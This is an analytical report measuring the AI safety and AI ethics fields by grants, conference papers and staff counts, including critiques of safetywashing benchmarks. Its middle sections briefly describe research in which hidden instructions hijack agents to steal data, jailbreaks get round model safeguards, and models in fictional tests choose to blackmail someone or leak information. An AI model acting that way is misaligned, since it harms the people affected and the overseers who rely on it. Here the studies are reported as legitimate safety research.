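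Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closest to providing totals, but their figures are sample sizes. The ethics sample has 937 papers from FAccT and 833 from AIES, whatever their subject, while 1,397 of the 1,780 safety papers come from their own search of publications by laboratories and individuals. Searching 20 laboratories instead of 35 would have lowered the safety total, and adding a law journal would have raised the ethics total. They acknowledge that their choices may have biased the samples.

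The samples are useful for comparing what the fields study. The ethics papers mainly cover discrimination, toxicity and exclusion. The safety papers most often cover faulty design and evaluation, such as models that fit their training data too closely and benchmarks that don't measure what they should. The safety collection therefore contains a lot of ordinary engineering, even though it draws on laboratories known for their concern about catastrophe.

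### What AI companies publish

Company research is even harder to count, because companies decide what to publish and where. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* covers work on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents, which is close to the catastrophic-risk agenda. It found 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or fewer than three a month combined. Most of the growth in safety papers at the conferences came after that period.

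*How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) examines how the share of safety research has changed at three companies. It covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publication index. A language model classified each one as safety, capabilities or something else, using only the title. The estimated safety share rose at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but fell at Anthropic. This surprised Finke, because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety. The margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the data can't support a firm ranking.

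Finke's program did not search the separate alignment site where Anthropic publishes many safety posts, which may explain part of the fall at Anthropic. After a reader pointed this out, Finke agreed to add those posts. The items counted also differ in size, since a post on a company's main blog may announce months of work by a large team, while an entry in DeepMind's index may be a short paper.

A more serious objection is that companies keep much of their research private. Another reader argued that what matters is safety's share of work on the most advanced language models, and that companies publish little of that work. They rarely reveal how they make their best models more capable, but they are often willing to publish safety research that doesn't help competitors.

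A company that publishes a larger share of its safety research than of its other research can look much more committed to safety than it is. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes eight of the safety projects and 12 of the others. Safety would make up 40 per cent of its publications but 10 per cent of its projects.

DeepMind's figures may instead understate safety's share of its research. The company publishes a lot of research on scientific subjects unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers that share. Some safety work may also be missing, since Finke reports hearing from safety researchers at DeepMind that it had become harder to get resources or permission to publish. The reader who raised the objection thought only the companies' internal data could answer the question.

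## Research that serves both agendas

The counts so far put each paper or grant under one label, but much research could belong to either agenda. A technique that shows how a model reaches its answers might reveal a racist lending rule or a plan to deceive the model's operators. Classifying such research differently can cut a count of safety papers by more than half.

### Four kinds of dual-purpose work

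Interpretability researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a concept, then trace how one pattern affects the next. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that interpretability is prominent in both ethics and safety papers. Ethics researchers often ask whether people turned down by an automated system get an explanation they can understand and act on. Safety researchers more often want to monitor and control the model, for example to catch one that hides its aims. The overlap is partial, since an explanation that helps a loan applicant may give an engineer little information about a large model's internal workings.

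In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several tests of AI agents' adversarial robustness, or resistance to deliberate attack. One test, InjecAgent, measures whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, in some cases to steal data. They also sent models forbidden requests inside "jailbreaks", wording meant to get round a model's safeguards. Defending against hidden instructions protects people from theft now, and blocking jailbreaks could stop someone from using a model to design a pathogen.

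Developers train a model on human preferences by asking people to compare pairs of answers, then adjusting the model to produce the kind people chose. This can make a chatbot less abusive, and some researchers see it as a first step towards AI that pursues the goals people intend. Preference training is one way of training a finished model further. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that such further training, when aimed at safe behaviour, made agents less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. But people may prefer answers that flatter them or share their prejudices, so preference training can also make a model worse.

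Auditing and evaluation measure what a system does. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) presents models with human-rights scenarios and scores their answers for physical and social harm, so it mainly tests for present harms. Wang and colleagues used a test more relevant to catastrophic risk, in which models made 100 decisions in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. The more capable models tended to behave worse.

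### Four sorting rules

Sorting papers by the author's stated motive is the only way to classify them that captures why people do the research. Under this rule, an interpretability paper counts towards catastrophic risk if its author says the research aims to prevent a loss of control. But many papers give no motive beyond improving a method, and authors have reasons to adjust the one they give. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers may describe their work as safety to appeal to grantmakers.

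Sorting papers by method is easier to repeat, because two people will usually agree on whether a paper is about interpretability. Toner and Acharya sorted their safety papers this way. But a paper's method doesn't show which agenda it serves. ETO's definition of safety research includes explainability and robustness, but its *Who cares about trust?* places both under "trustworthy AI", alongside fairness and gender bias.

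The harm a paper addresses is a better guide to which agenda it serves, because the two agendas disagree about harms. It works well for a study of biased hiring software but badly for a general method whose authors name no harm.

Sorting by funder needs only the acknowledgements, but many funders, including the OpenAI Foundation, pay for both kinds of work.

The rules classify *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) differently. The paper examines 56 benchmarks, or standard tests, using results from 53 models. Seventeen test capability and 39 test safety, including bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests.

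| Rule | What the paper contains | Where the paper goes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated motive | A wish to strengthen evaluation by finding tests that fall short of their claims | Neither agenda in particular |
| Method | Evaluation | Both agendas |
| Harm addressed | Several harms, with the closest attention to racial and gender bias | Mainly present harms |
| Funder | Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the MacArthur Foundation, OpenAI, Microsoft and others | Either agenda, or company research |

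The funder rule doesn't assign the study to a single agenda. Angelina Wang acknowledges support from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which would suggest the study belongs under catastrophic risk. Sanmi Koyejo acknowledges support from the MacArthur Foundation, a co-chair of Humanity AI, as well as OpenAI and Google. These acknowledgements are for support to individual researchers, so they don't establish who paid for the study.

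Sorting papers by the harm they name, with a separate count of those that name none, would probably mislead readers least. The separate count might be large, but readers could then see how much of a total depends on someone's judgement.

### A recount of the conference papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* assigned each of its 2,328 safety papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS to one of 17 subfields. Interpretability has 657 papers, alignment training (which presumably includes most training on human preferences) has 457, and adversarial robustness has 298. Together they account for 1,412 papers, or 61 per cent. The table treats these three subfields as dual-purpose and gives estimates of the number of papers on catastrophic risk under three rules.

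| Rule | Treatment of the 1,412 papers | Total | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Count all of them | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Split | Count half of them | 1,622 | 2.9% |
| Strict | Count none of them | 916 | 1.6% |

The inclusive rule counts every dual-purpose paper towards both catastrophic risk and present harms. It gives the largest total but makes the agendas harder to compare. The two totals share 1,412 papers, so adding them would count those papers twice.

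The split rule avoids double counting, but nothing in the data supports a weight of one half. Counting a quarter of each dual-purpose paper gives 1,269, and counting three-quarters gives 1,975. A researcher could choose a separate weight for each subfield, which would be more realistic but would add more numbers that critics could dispute.

The strict rule excludes papers whose authors worry about catastrophe, but keeps some that may not be about it. The 916 papers it keeps include 286 on red-teaming and 199 on safeguards, subjects that can involve racist abuse as easily as biological weapons. Removing both groups leaves 431 papers, or 0.8 per cent of all accepted papers. The largest remaining group is the 164 papers on scalable oversight.

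An even narrower count, limited to control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk, gives 101 papers, or 4.3 per cent of the safety total. Silva found 1.3 per cent for the same four subjects in a different collection. Scheming and dangerous-capability tests were almost absent from the conferences in the early years, so the gap may partly reflect the 2026 papers, which Silva's data don't include.

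Even the inclusive total isn't an upper limit, because some of the explainability papers the study classed separately could also help people monitor a dangerous system.

### The safetywashing objection

A harsher criticism is that some research labelled as safety mainly makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety gains "safetywashing". Many of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which is itself concerned with catastrophic risk.

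They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. They collected the models' results on 12 general tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the results on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results.

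Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 that they are reversed, and 0 that they are unrelated. The general tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to capability is hard to tell apart from a capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

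| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA and QuALITY | 0.78 and 0.89 |
| Robustness to misleading text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three types of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
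| Bias | Three benchmarks | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Not just repeating the user's view | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

A higher score on any of these benchmarks is meant to indicate a safer model, but a company could raise its scores on the ones that correlate strongly with capability simply by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and knew more that could help someone make a weapon, so those dangers are unlikely to disappear as models advance.

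For the recount, the results cast most doubt on alignment training and scalable oversight, which together have 621 papers. Removing both would leave 1,707. But the correlations apply to benchmarks, and a paper can use a poor benchmark and still make a useful contribution. For instance, researchers can use GPQA, a set of hard science questions, to test whether an oversight method helps people get correct answers from a model they can't easily check, even if stronger models answer more of the questions unaided. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to ignore such limits once a benchmark becomes popular. They did not test interpretability, the largest subfield, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

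A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' summary of their paper, offered another explanation for the high correlations. Newer models are more capable, and their developers have usually done more safety work on them, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. The reader added that choosing different models could change a correlation. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show causes and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a starting point for deciding which problems will remain as models grow.

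Ren and colleagues also argue that researchers should leave alone the problems that scaling will solve and work on the rest. This advice is reasonable if capability improves safety quickly enough, but it is weaker for problems that could do serious damage before better models arrive.

### Later tests of the safetywashing result

Desai and colleagues partly confirmed the result with more models and benchmarks. Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with their rankings on capability tests than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. Tests of refusal and excessive refusal seemed to measure something separate from capability. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

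They also found a problem with BBQ, a popular test for present harms. For example, BBQ asks which of two people who go to the gym is strong when the text doesn't say. A model that picks the man may be biased or may just reason badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test AI companies report when they release a model, so work on present harms is open to safetywashing too.

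Test format may explain some of the earlier correlations. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Several of the benchmarks with high correlations in the 2024 study are multiple-choice, like many general tests, whereas the jailbreak tests are graded on free-text answers. Format can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench is also graded on free-text answers and has a correlation of 0.79.

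Wang and colleagues show how unstable correlations from a few models can be. In R-Judge, one of their benchmarks, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Skill at recognising harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with a general knowledge test among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20. Skill at recognising both kinds of record had a correlation of 0.71 with the same test, so the link between safety and capability depended on which part of the score someone used.

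R-Judge's headline score, F1, also rewards a program that makes no judgement. F1 combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records found). About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models tested scored.

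Results from more recent models give little reason to expect that greater capability will remove present harms. In the *HEARSAYBENCH* results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

### How reliably people and models sort papers

Applying a sorting rule to thousands of papers requires a language model or a great deal of human labour. In the conference count, both people and language models were unreliable at judging a paper's relevance to human extinction. The model did score each paper on a seven-point scale for how centrally it addressed safety. This was easier to judge, but a paper entirely about stopping chatbots from insulting people could score highly.

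Broader questions seem to produce more agreement. On a sample of 120 papers, two people agreed closely with the model that sorted Roytburg and Miller's papers into safety and ethics. But CSET researchers agreed only 75 per cent of the time on whether an article concerned safety at all. The maker of *The Guardrail*, a website that uses a language model to find new safety papers, says the model "isn't perfect" but catches most things.

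Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had one person categorise all 3,550 of their papers from titles and abstracts. They shuffled the papers and the list of categories to reduce bias, but with only one annotator they couldn't measure agreement between annotators. Their method does have an advantage for dual-purpose research, because the annotator could give each paper up to three categories. The annotator went through the collection once using only the categories for each paper's own field and once using those for both fields, so an ethics paper about opaque models could also receive a category from the safety list.

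Errors in the large subfields matter most. If a model wrongly assigned a tenth of the 1,412 dual-purpose papers to catastrophic risk, it would add about 141 papers, more than the 101 in the narrowest count. Sorting by abstract may also become harder. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the wording of safety papers is growing more like that of ethics papers. They suspect that AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform, may account for some of the recent change.

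## How many people work on each agenda

Paper counts leave out policy staff, campaigners and many engineers who work on safety at AI companies. The best-known headcount put the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2025. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for AI ethics, and the safety count includes several organisations that would belong in an ethics count.

### The estimates of 2022

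In 2022, McAleese estimated that about 300 people were doing technical AI safety research and 100 were doing non-technical AI safety work, such as research on policy and governance. He listed the organisations he knew of, estimated how many full-time researchers each had, and added independent researchers. He preferred to use an organisation's staff page, followed by answers from people who worked there, lists of published authors, and LinkedIn. As in his later estimate of spending, he left out work on present harms such as bias.

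The non-technical figure was the less reliable of the two. It was 93 when a reader went through the list and argued that it should be about 55, because several of the institutes had only a few people working on AI safety. McAleese accepted some of the corrections. He lowered his count from 10 researchers to 4 for both Epoch AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies AI's effects on society.

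80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on careers meant to do a lot of good, also estimated the number at 400 that December. It combined three estimates, each with a 90 per cent range.

| Starting point | Technical safety | Mean | Governance and strategy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations | 76–536 | 196 | 51–359 | 151 |
| Gavin Leech's estimate, which includes academics | 125–1,848 | 580 | 48–268 | 100 |
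| McAleese's list, with some organisations moved between categories | 110–552 | 267 | 36–193 | 81 |

80,000 Hours took the geometric mean of the three estimates (the cube root of their product). This gives about 312 technical and 107 governance workers, or roughly 400 in total, with a 90 per cent range of 200 to 1,000. McAleese's total matches this, but the match is weak confirmation because his list was one of the three inputs. AI Watch was missing several well-known researchers. For technical work, the estimate that included academics was about three times AI Watch's, so much of the uncertainty was about universities.

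### The list of 2025

McAleese repeated the exercise with a longer list in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). The first edition listed 620 technical FTEs and 489 non-technical ones. He found organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. He called the final number for each organisation "an intuitive guess". Where only some staff worked on safety, he guessed the fraction.

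McAleese's list originally included Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. After a reader pointed this out, he merged the rows and gave the organisation 30 people. The corrected rows add up to 629 people, or 604 without three organisations that had closed, which matches his revised technical total. He also raised the non-technical total to 500, but his published table still lists 45 organisations with 489 people, so the other 11 people can't be checked.

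Deciding which organisations belong on the list is harder. The non-technical part includes 15 people at the AI Now Institute, 15 at the Ada Lovelace Institute and 50 at the European AI Office, who together make up 80 of the 489 people. AI Now works mainly on present harms, and the European AI Office enforces a law that covers far more than catastrophic risk.

The Leverhulme Centre has 25 people on the 2025 list, although McAleese had settled on 4 in 2022. An employee told him that the centre also works on ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of very advanced AI. McAleese agreed he could lower the figure.

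Such changes make the field's growth hard to measure. McAleese's estimate of the number of people doing non-technical work rose fivefold in three years, from 100 to 500. But organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 people in his 2025 table, nearly three times the number he counted in 2022. Some of them had hired many more people, but he also added organisations that his earlier count had left out and counted some more generously.

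The list probably undercounts governments and universities. It gives Britain's AI Security Institute 75 people, 50 of them technical, but the institute said in 2026 that it had more than 100 technical staff. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that his own group had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 on the list, and said that Chinese groups were missing. He also argued that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who work on safety without using the label.

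McAleese agreed with that last point. He gave the example of a researcher who splits her time between testing language models and working on new alignment methods, and who would not appear in his count. The conference data suggest there are many such people, since most of the safety papers from 2026 had no visible link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder.

### Objections to the growth figures

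McAleese estimated the number of technical FTEs had grown by 21 per cent a year. One reader thought research on making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, which would mean safety was falling behind.

The 21 per cent growth rate is probably too low. For simplicity, McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, which overstates the early numbers and makes later growth look slower. His data give Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company began. Another reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had 30 people at most, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. His separate estimates of 300 technical workers in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of 26 per cent a year, though some of that increase comes from a more complete list.

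A third reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept rising. In 2022 he estimated that the technical field had fewer than 50 people in 2016, but the new data showed more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese always discovers people late, the true figure for 2025 might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than published, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical workers.

McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed his method. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its present size. He now assumes a constant size, which raises the figures for past years even if the list of organisations stays the same. The revisions therefore exaggerate how many people he had missed, though the evidence from universities still points to an undercount.

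Readers also disagreed about what to compare the total with. One cited 690,900 green jobs in Britain in 2023, but that figure includes many jobs that aren't research. McAleese preferred to compare it with projects such as the mapping of the human genome, which he estimated involved about 3,000 researchers. He thought a few thousand talented people could make progress on a major technical problem. His figures for those projects came from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough.

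### The field since 2025

Nobody seems to have published a full count for 2026. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, in a version online in September 2026, still cites the 1,100 figure and says it may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups. That description fits most of the technical list, but not AI Now or the Ada Lovelace Institute.

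80,000 Hours estimates that "a few thousand people" now focus on the most important risks from very advanced AI, but it doesn't show how it reached that number. It also defines those risks broadly, to include power grabs by small groups using AI and the mistreatment of AI systems that might have interests of their own.

Training programmes give a better idea of recent growth. A fieldbuilder who reviewed hiring in April 2026 expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships that year. If a fellowship lasts three months on average, 2,000 fellows would do as much work during their training as 500 full-time researchers do in a year. That is almost as many researchers as on McAleese's whole technical list. The number of fellows who stay in the field is uncertain. MATS says that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but it is one of the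 most selective programmes, and some people complete more than one fellowship.

### Safety staff at AI companies

McAleese's 2025 list includes 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus 10 non-technical staff each at DeepMind and OpenAI. Readers were surprised the numbers were so small, and one thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. McAleese explained that he counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and accepted that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

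A 2026 search of public profiles found far more people. The companies would not say how many safety staff they had, so the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search for them. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mint's reprint of Olson's column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so the safety staff made up at most 3.4 per cent. Olson (2026) argued from these results in the column, first titled *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the companies employed very few people to make AI safe.

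Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It counted people who align models with human values, who keep the systems secure, and who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. The last group works on a present harm, and security staff may work on either agenda, so the 373 is not a count of people working on catastrophic risk. Glass.ai also included fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who report bugs for a reward, some of whom may not be among the 11,000 employees.

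The companies thought the estimate was too low. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of all its main teams' work. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and DeepMind said people across the company contributed. All three declined to give their own numbers. Their objection is reasonable, since an engineer with a general job title may spend most of her week on safety, but it also lets a company claim a large safety effort that outsiders can't check.

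Reorganisations make changes over time even harder to follow. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team in 2023 and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, put its size at about 20 people. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and both leaders left. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company placed its safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety in July 2026. A merger like that can remove a team from a count without anyone changing jobs, or it can hide a real cut in staff.

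### Responsible-AI teams

Several technology companies cut or broke up their responsible-AI teams from late 2022. Twitter dismissed nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022. Microsoft's ethics and society team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in 2022, and the company closed it in March 2023. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later in 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI work.

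These cuts are evidence that support for work on present harms is shrinking, but they don't show how many people still do it. Two months after Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, it said it had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. If the others spent half their time on it, the total would be about 240 full-time equivalents, twice the number Glass.ai found at Anthropic. Microsoft's responsible-AI work also covers security, reliability and legal compliance, so only part of that effort goes to present harms.

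Content-safety teams are a worse proxy. Meta has said that about 40,000 people work on safety and security for its platforms, many of them contractors who review posts. Some deal with AI-generated fraud or abuse, but most of what they review is unrelated to harms from AI systems. Including even a tenth of them would add 4,000 people, far more than any other figure.

### Two recounts of the 2025 list

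Some objections imply that the count is too high and others that it is too low, so here are two recounts, one narrow and one broad. Both start from the 1,093 people in McAleese's published rows after the correction for Apart Research. The narrow count includes only people at organisations that deal mainly with the dangers of advanced AI, plus a quarter of the staff at the Leverhulme Centre. The broad count includes anyone whose job is to make AI safe, whatever the harm, and uses Glass.ai's company figures instead of McAleese's.

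| Rule | Change to the 1,093 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Remove the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and the European AI Office (80), and three-quarters of the Leverhulme Centre (19) | 994 |
| Broad | Replace 105 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with Glass.ai's 373 at four companies | 1,361 |

Neither rule gives a good count of academics. Readers suggested adding eight people at the Berkeley centre and ten at DeepMind. These additions would almost cancel out the reduction for the Leverhulme Centre in the narrow total.

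Dual-purpose research affects the count more. McAleese classifies 122 people as working at organisations and teams that mainly study interpretability, including all 40 at Anthropic. A strict count of work on catastrophic risk would exclude them and fall to 872. The published total of 1,100 is therefore a fair estimate of the staff at known safety organisations, but fewer people may work on catastrophic risk, and more may work on AI safety.

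### What company safety staff cost

McAleese estimated that AI companies' safety staff cost about $32 million in 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. McAleese multiplied the number of people on the safety teams by their pay. For example, 100 people at $320,000 each would come to $32 million.

The formula multiplies headcount by pay, so an error in either number changes the result by the same proportion. Using the 373 people that Glass.ai found and the same $320,000 would give about $119 million, and doubling the pay as well would give $239 million. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for 2026, and they include staff who work on present harms, but they show how far out of date the 2023 figure may be. The companies have grown quickly since then, and much of their employees' pay comes in shares that have risen in value.

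The formula also leaves out computing power, which may cost more than the staff. The 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power promised to the Superalignment team could easily have been worth more than the salaries of 20 researchers. Outsiders can't work out what a company spends on safety without knowing how much computing power each team actually used, and companies don't publish that.

### Why AI ethics has no headcount

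Career advisers and funders count AI safety workers to judge how neglected the field is, and they keep lists of organisations for their own purposes. McAleese got some of his data from Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. AI ethics has no equivalent of 80,000 Hours, and many of the people who work on present harms would not describe AI as their field. For example, a lawyer who challenges a welfare agency's fraud-detection software may spend the rest of the year on housing cases.

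The result would also depend heavily on which organisations a researcher counted. AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute each have 15 people on McAleese's list. Fifty groups of that size working on present harms would employ 750 people, well below the 1,100 for AI safety, while 100 groups would employ 1,500. A researcher could reach either total by deciding whether to include trade unions, consumer groups and digital-rights organisations that campaign on AI among other subjects.

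Conference authors are easier to count. Among the papers that Roytburg and Miller collected, those purely on safety had about a third more authors than those purely on ethics. But an author may have helped with a single paper and then moved to another subject.

Attendance has similar problems as a measure. FAccT took in $187,000 in registration fees in 2022, which would mean about 935 paying participants if the average fee was $200, or 468 if it was $400. Some of them were students or company staff whose main work was something else, and many people who study present harms did not attend. Even an exact attendance figure would be little help in estimating how many hours participants spent on the subject.

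Job titles and research profiles could help track how many people work on each agenda over time. McAleese found 45 researchers who listed "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Someone could easily do the same for "AI ethics" or "algorithmic fairness". These counts would show whether the labels were spreading, but people choose their own labels, and a professor who lists five interests may work on only one. Searching for job titles would also pick up compliance officers at banks and miss a sociologist who studies warehouse surveillance.

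A survey asking people in both fields what share of their working time they spent on present harms, catastrophic risk, or methods that serve both would be more useful than any of these proxies. Such answers can change a figure considerably. The Berkeley researcher's correction showed that his group was almost twice the size McAleese had listed. Until someone runs such a survey, comparing the 1,100 with a guess about AI ethics mostly reflects how carefully people have looked for each group.

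## What the figures show about neglect

Which agenda looks more neglected depends on whether one counts money or papers. Work on catastrophic AI risk now has far more identifiable funding than work on present AI harms, but counts of conference papers show either a roughly even split between safety and ethics or twice as many papers on ethics. Nobody has counted staff on both sides. Even perfect counts would not show how much good an extra dollar would do in each agenda, which is what a donor needs to know.

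### The cases side by side

The last column of the table gives the most likely error when someone uses the figures to compare the two agendas.

| Unit and year | What counts | Catastrophic risk or safety | Present harms or ethics | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants, 2023 | Three AI safety funders; ten foundations' pledge for public-interest AI | About $80m | $200m over an unknown period | Catastrophic risk too low, as smaller donors are missing; present harms unclear |
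| Grants, 2026 | Seven funders' expected giving; Humanity AI's pledge | About $1.77bn | $100m a year on average | Catastrophic risk too high, as some grants cover several years or other subjects; present harms too low, as other foundations are missing |
| British public money, yearly | AI Security Institute's 2025 plan; Responsible AI UK and the AI Economics Institute | £60m | About £14m | Present harms too low, as ordinary research grants are missing |
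| US National Science Foundation programmes, 2019–2024 | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems; Fairness in AI | $20m in all | Up to $20m in all | Catastrophic risk too high, as the safety programme covered ordinary reliability |
| US testing body, 2026 | CAISI's budget | About $10m | No comparable figure | Catastrophic risk too low, as other agencies are missing |
| Articles, 2018–2023 | ETO's broad definition of safety | About 45,000 | Partly in the safety figure | Far too high for catastrophic risk |
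| Conference papers, 2020–2025 | Roytburg and Miller's keywords | 2,874 | 2,959 | Ethics too low, as the keywords missed more of it |
| Conference papers, 2020–2025 | Silva's narrow definition of safety | 2,182 | 4,226 | Safety too low, as blogs and preprints are missing |
| Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Misalignment and the most advanced models | 2,328, or 916 without dual-purpose work | No total | The larger figure is too high for catastrophic risk |
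| Staff, 2025 | People at known AI safety organisations | About 1,100 FTEs | No count | Safety too low, as many academics are missing |
| Company staff, 2026 | Full-time safety staff at four AI companies | 373 | Partly in the safety figure | Too low for safety, perhaps too high for catastrophic risk |

Catastrophic risk is ahead in both the 2026 grants and the British budgets, while ethics is level or ahead in the two comparisons of papers. Timing explains part of the difference, because grants from 2026 will pay for papers that appear in 2027 or later, and both paper comparisons end in 2025. The other likely reason is that university salaries support many ethics papers without appearing in any list of grants, while much safety money pays for work that never becomes a conference paper.

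All eleven rows have a figure for catastrophic risk or safety, but five have no separate figure for present harms or ethics. These gaps exist mostly because few people have a reason to count that work, so they don't show that little of it exists.

### The philanthropic comparison in 2023 and 2026

Whether the ten foundations or the three safety funders spent more in 2023 depends on how many years the foundations' $200 million pledge covered, which the foundations never said. If it covered one year, they spent 2.5 times as much as the safety funders. If it covered five, they spent $40 million a year, half as much as the safety funders. The two groups would have spent the same amount if the pledge covered two and a half years.

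Public-interest AI also covers more than present harms. Grants mainly about present harms made up $3 million of the first $8 million from Humanity AI's pooled fund, or 37.5 per cent. If the 2023 money had the same mix, present harms would have received only $75 million even on the one-year reading, slightly less than the safety funders' $80 million. But the 2023 figures can't establish which agenda had more money, because the $80 million leaves out other safety donors and the $200 million leaves out every foundation that didn't join the announcement.

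The 2026 comparison is more lopsided. The wide definition of catastrophic-risk funding includes all $1.77 billion that seven funders may give or commit. The narrow definition excludes the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences, which also fund much other work, and counts 39 per cent of the remaining $1.4 billion. The 39 per cent is the share of conference safety papers left under the strict rule for dual-purpose research. Grants may not divide in the same proportions as papers, so the result is rough.

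| Definitions for 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Public-interest AI or present harms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide for catastrophic risk | $1.77bn | $100m | 18 to 1 |
| Narrow for catastrophic risk | $550m | $100m | 5.5 to 1 |
| Narrow for both | $550m | $37.5m | 15 to 1 |
| Narrow for catastrophic risk, wide for the other side | $550m | $367m | 1.5 to 1 |

The $367 million in the last row is Humanity AI's yearly average plus two other sums. The first is $67 million a year for AI tools for workers such as public defenders and parole officers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders promised in July 2025 to spend $1 billion on these tools over 15 years. The second is the $200 million that Anthropic has committed to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market, all counted in one year. Including both sums is generous. A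 tool for parole officers, for example, is not research on discrimination and might even cause discrimination.

Reversing the order would also require spreading Coefficient Giving's whole $1 billion over the years in which it is paid out. Its grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI pay out about 42 per cent of their value each year, and applying that rate to the $1 billion would cut the narrow total to about $320 million. However, this leaves out money that grantees will receive in 2026 from earlier commitments, including part of the $351 million from 2025. Catastrophic risk almost certainly has more philanthropic money in 2026 than present harms, though nobody knows the gap as precisely as the 18-to-1 ratio suggests.

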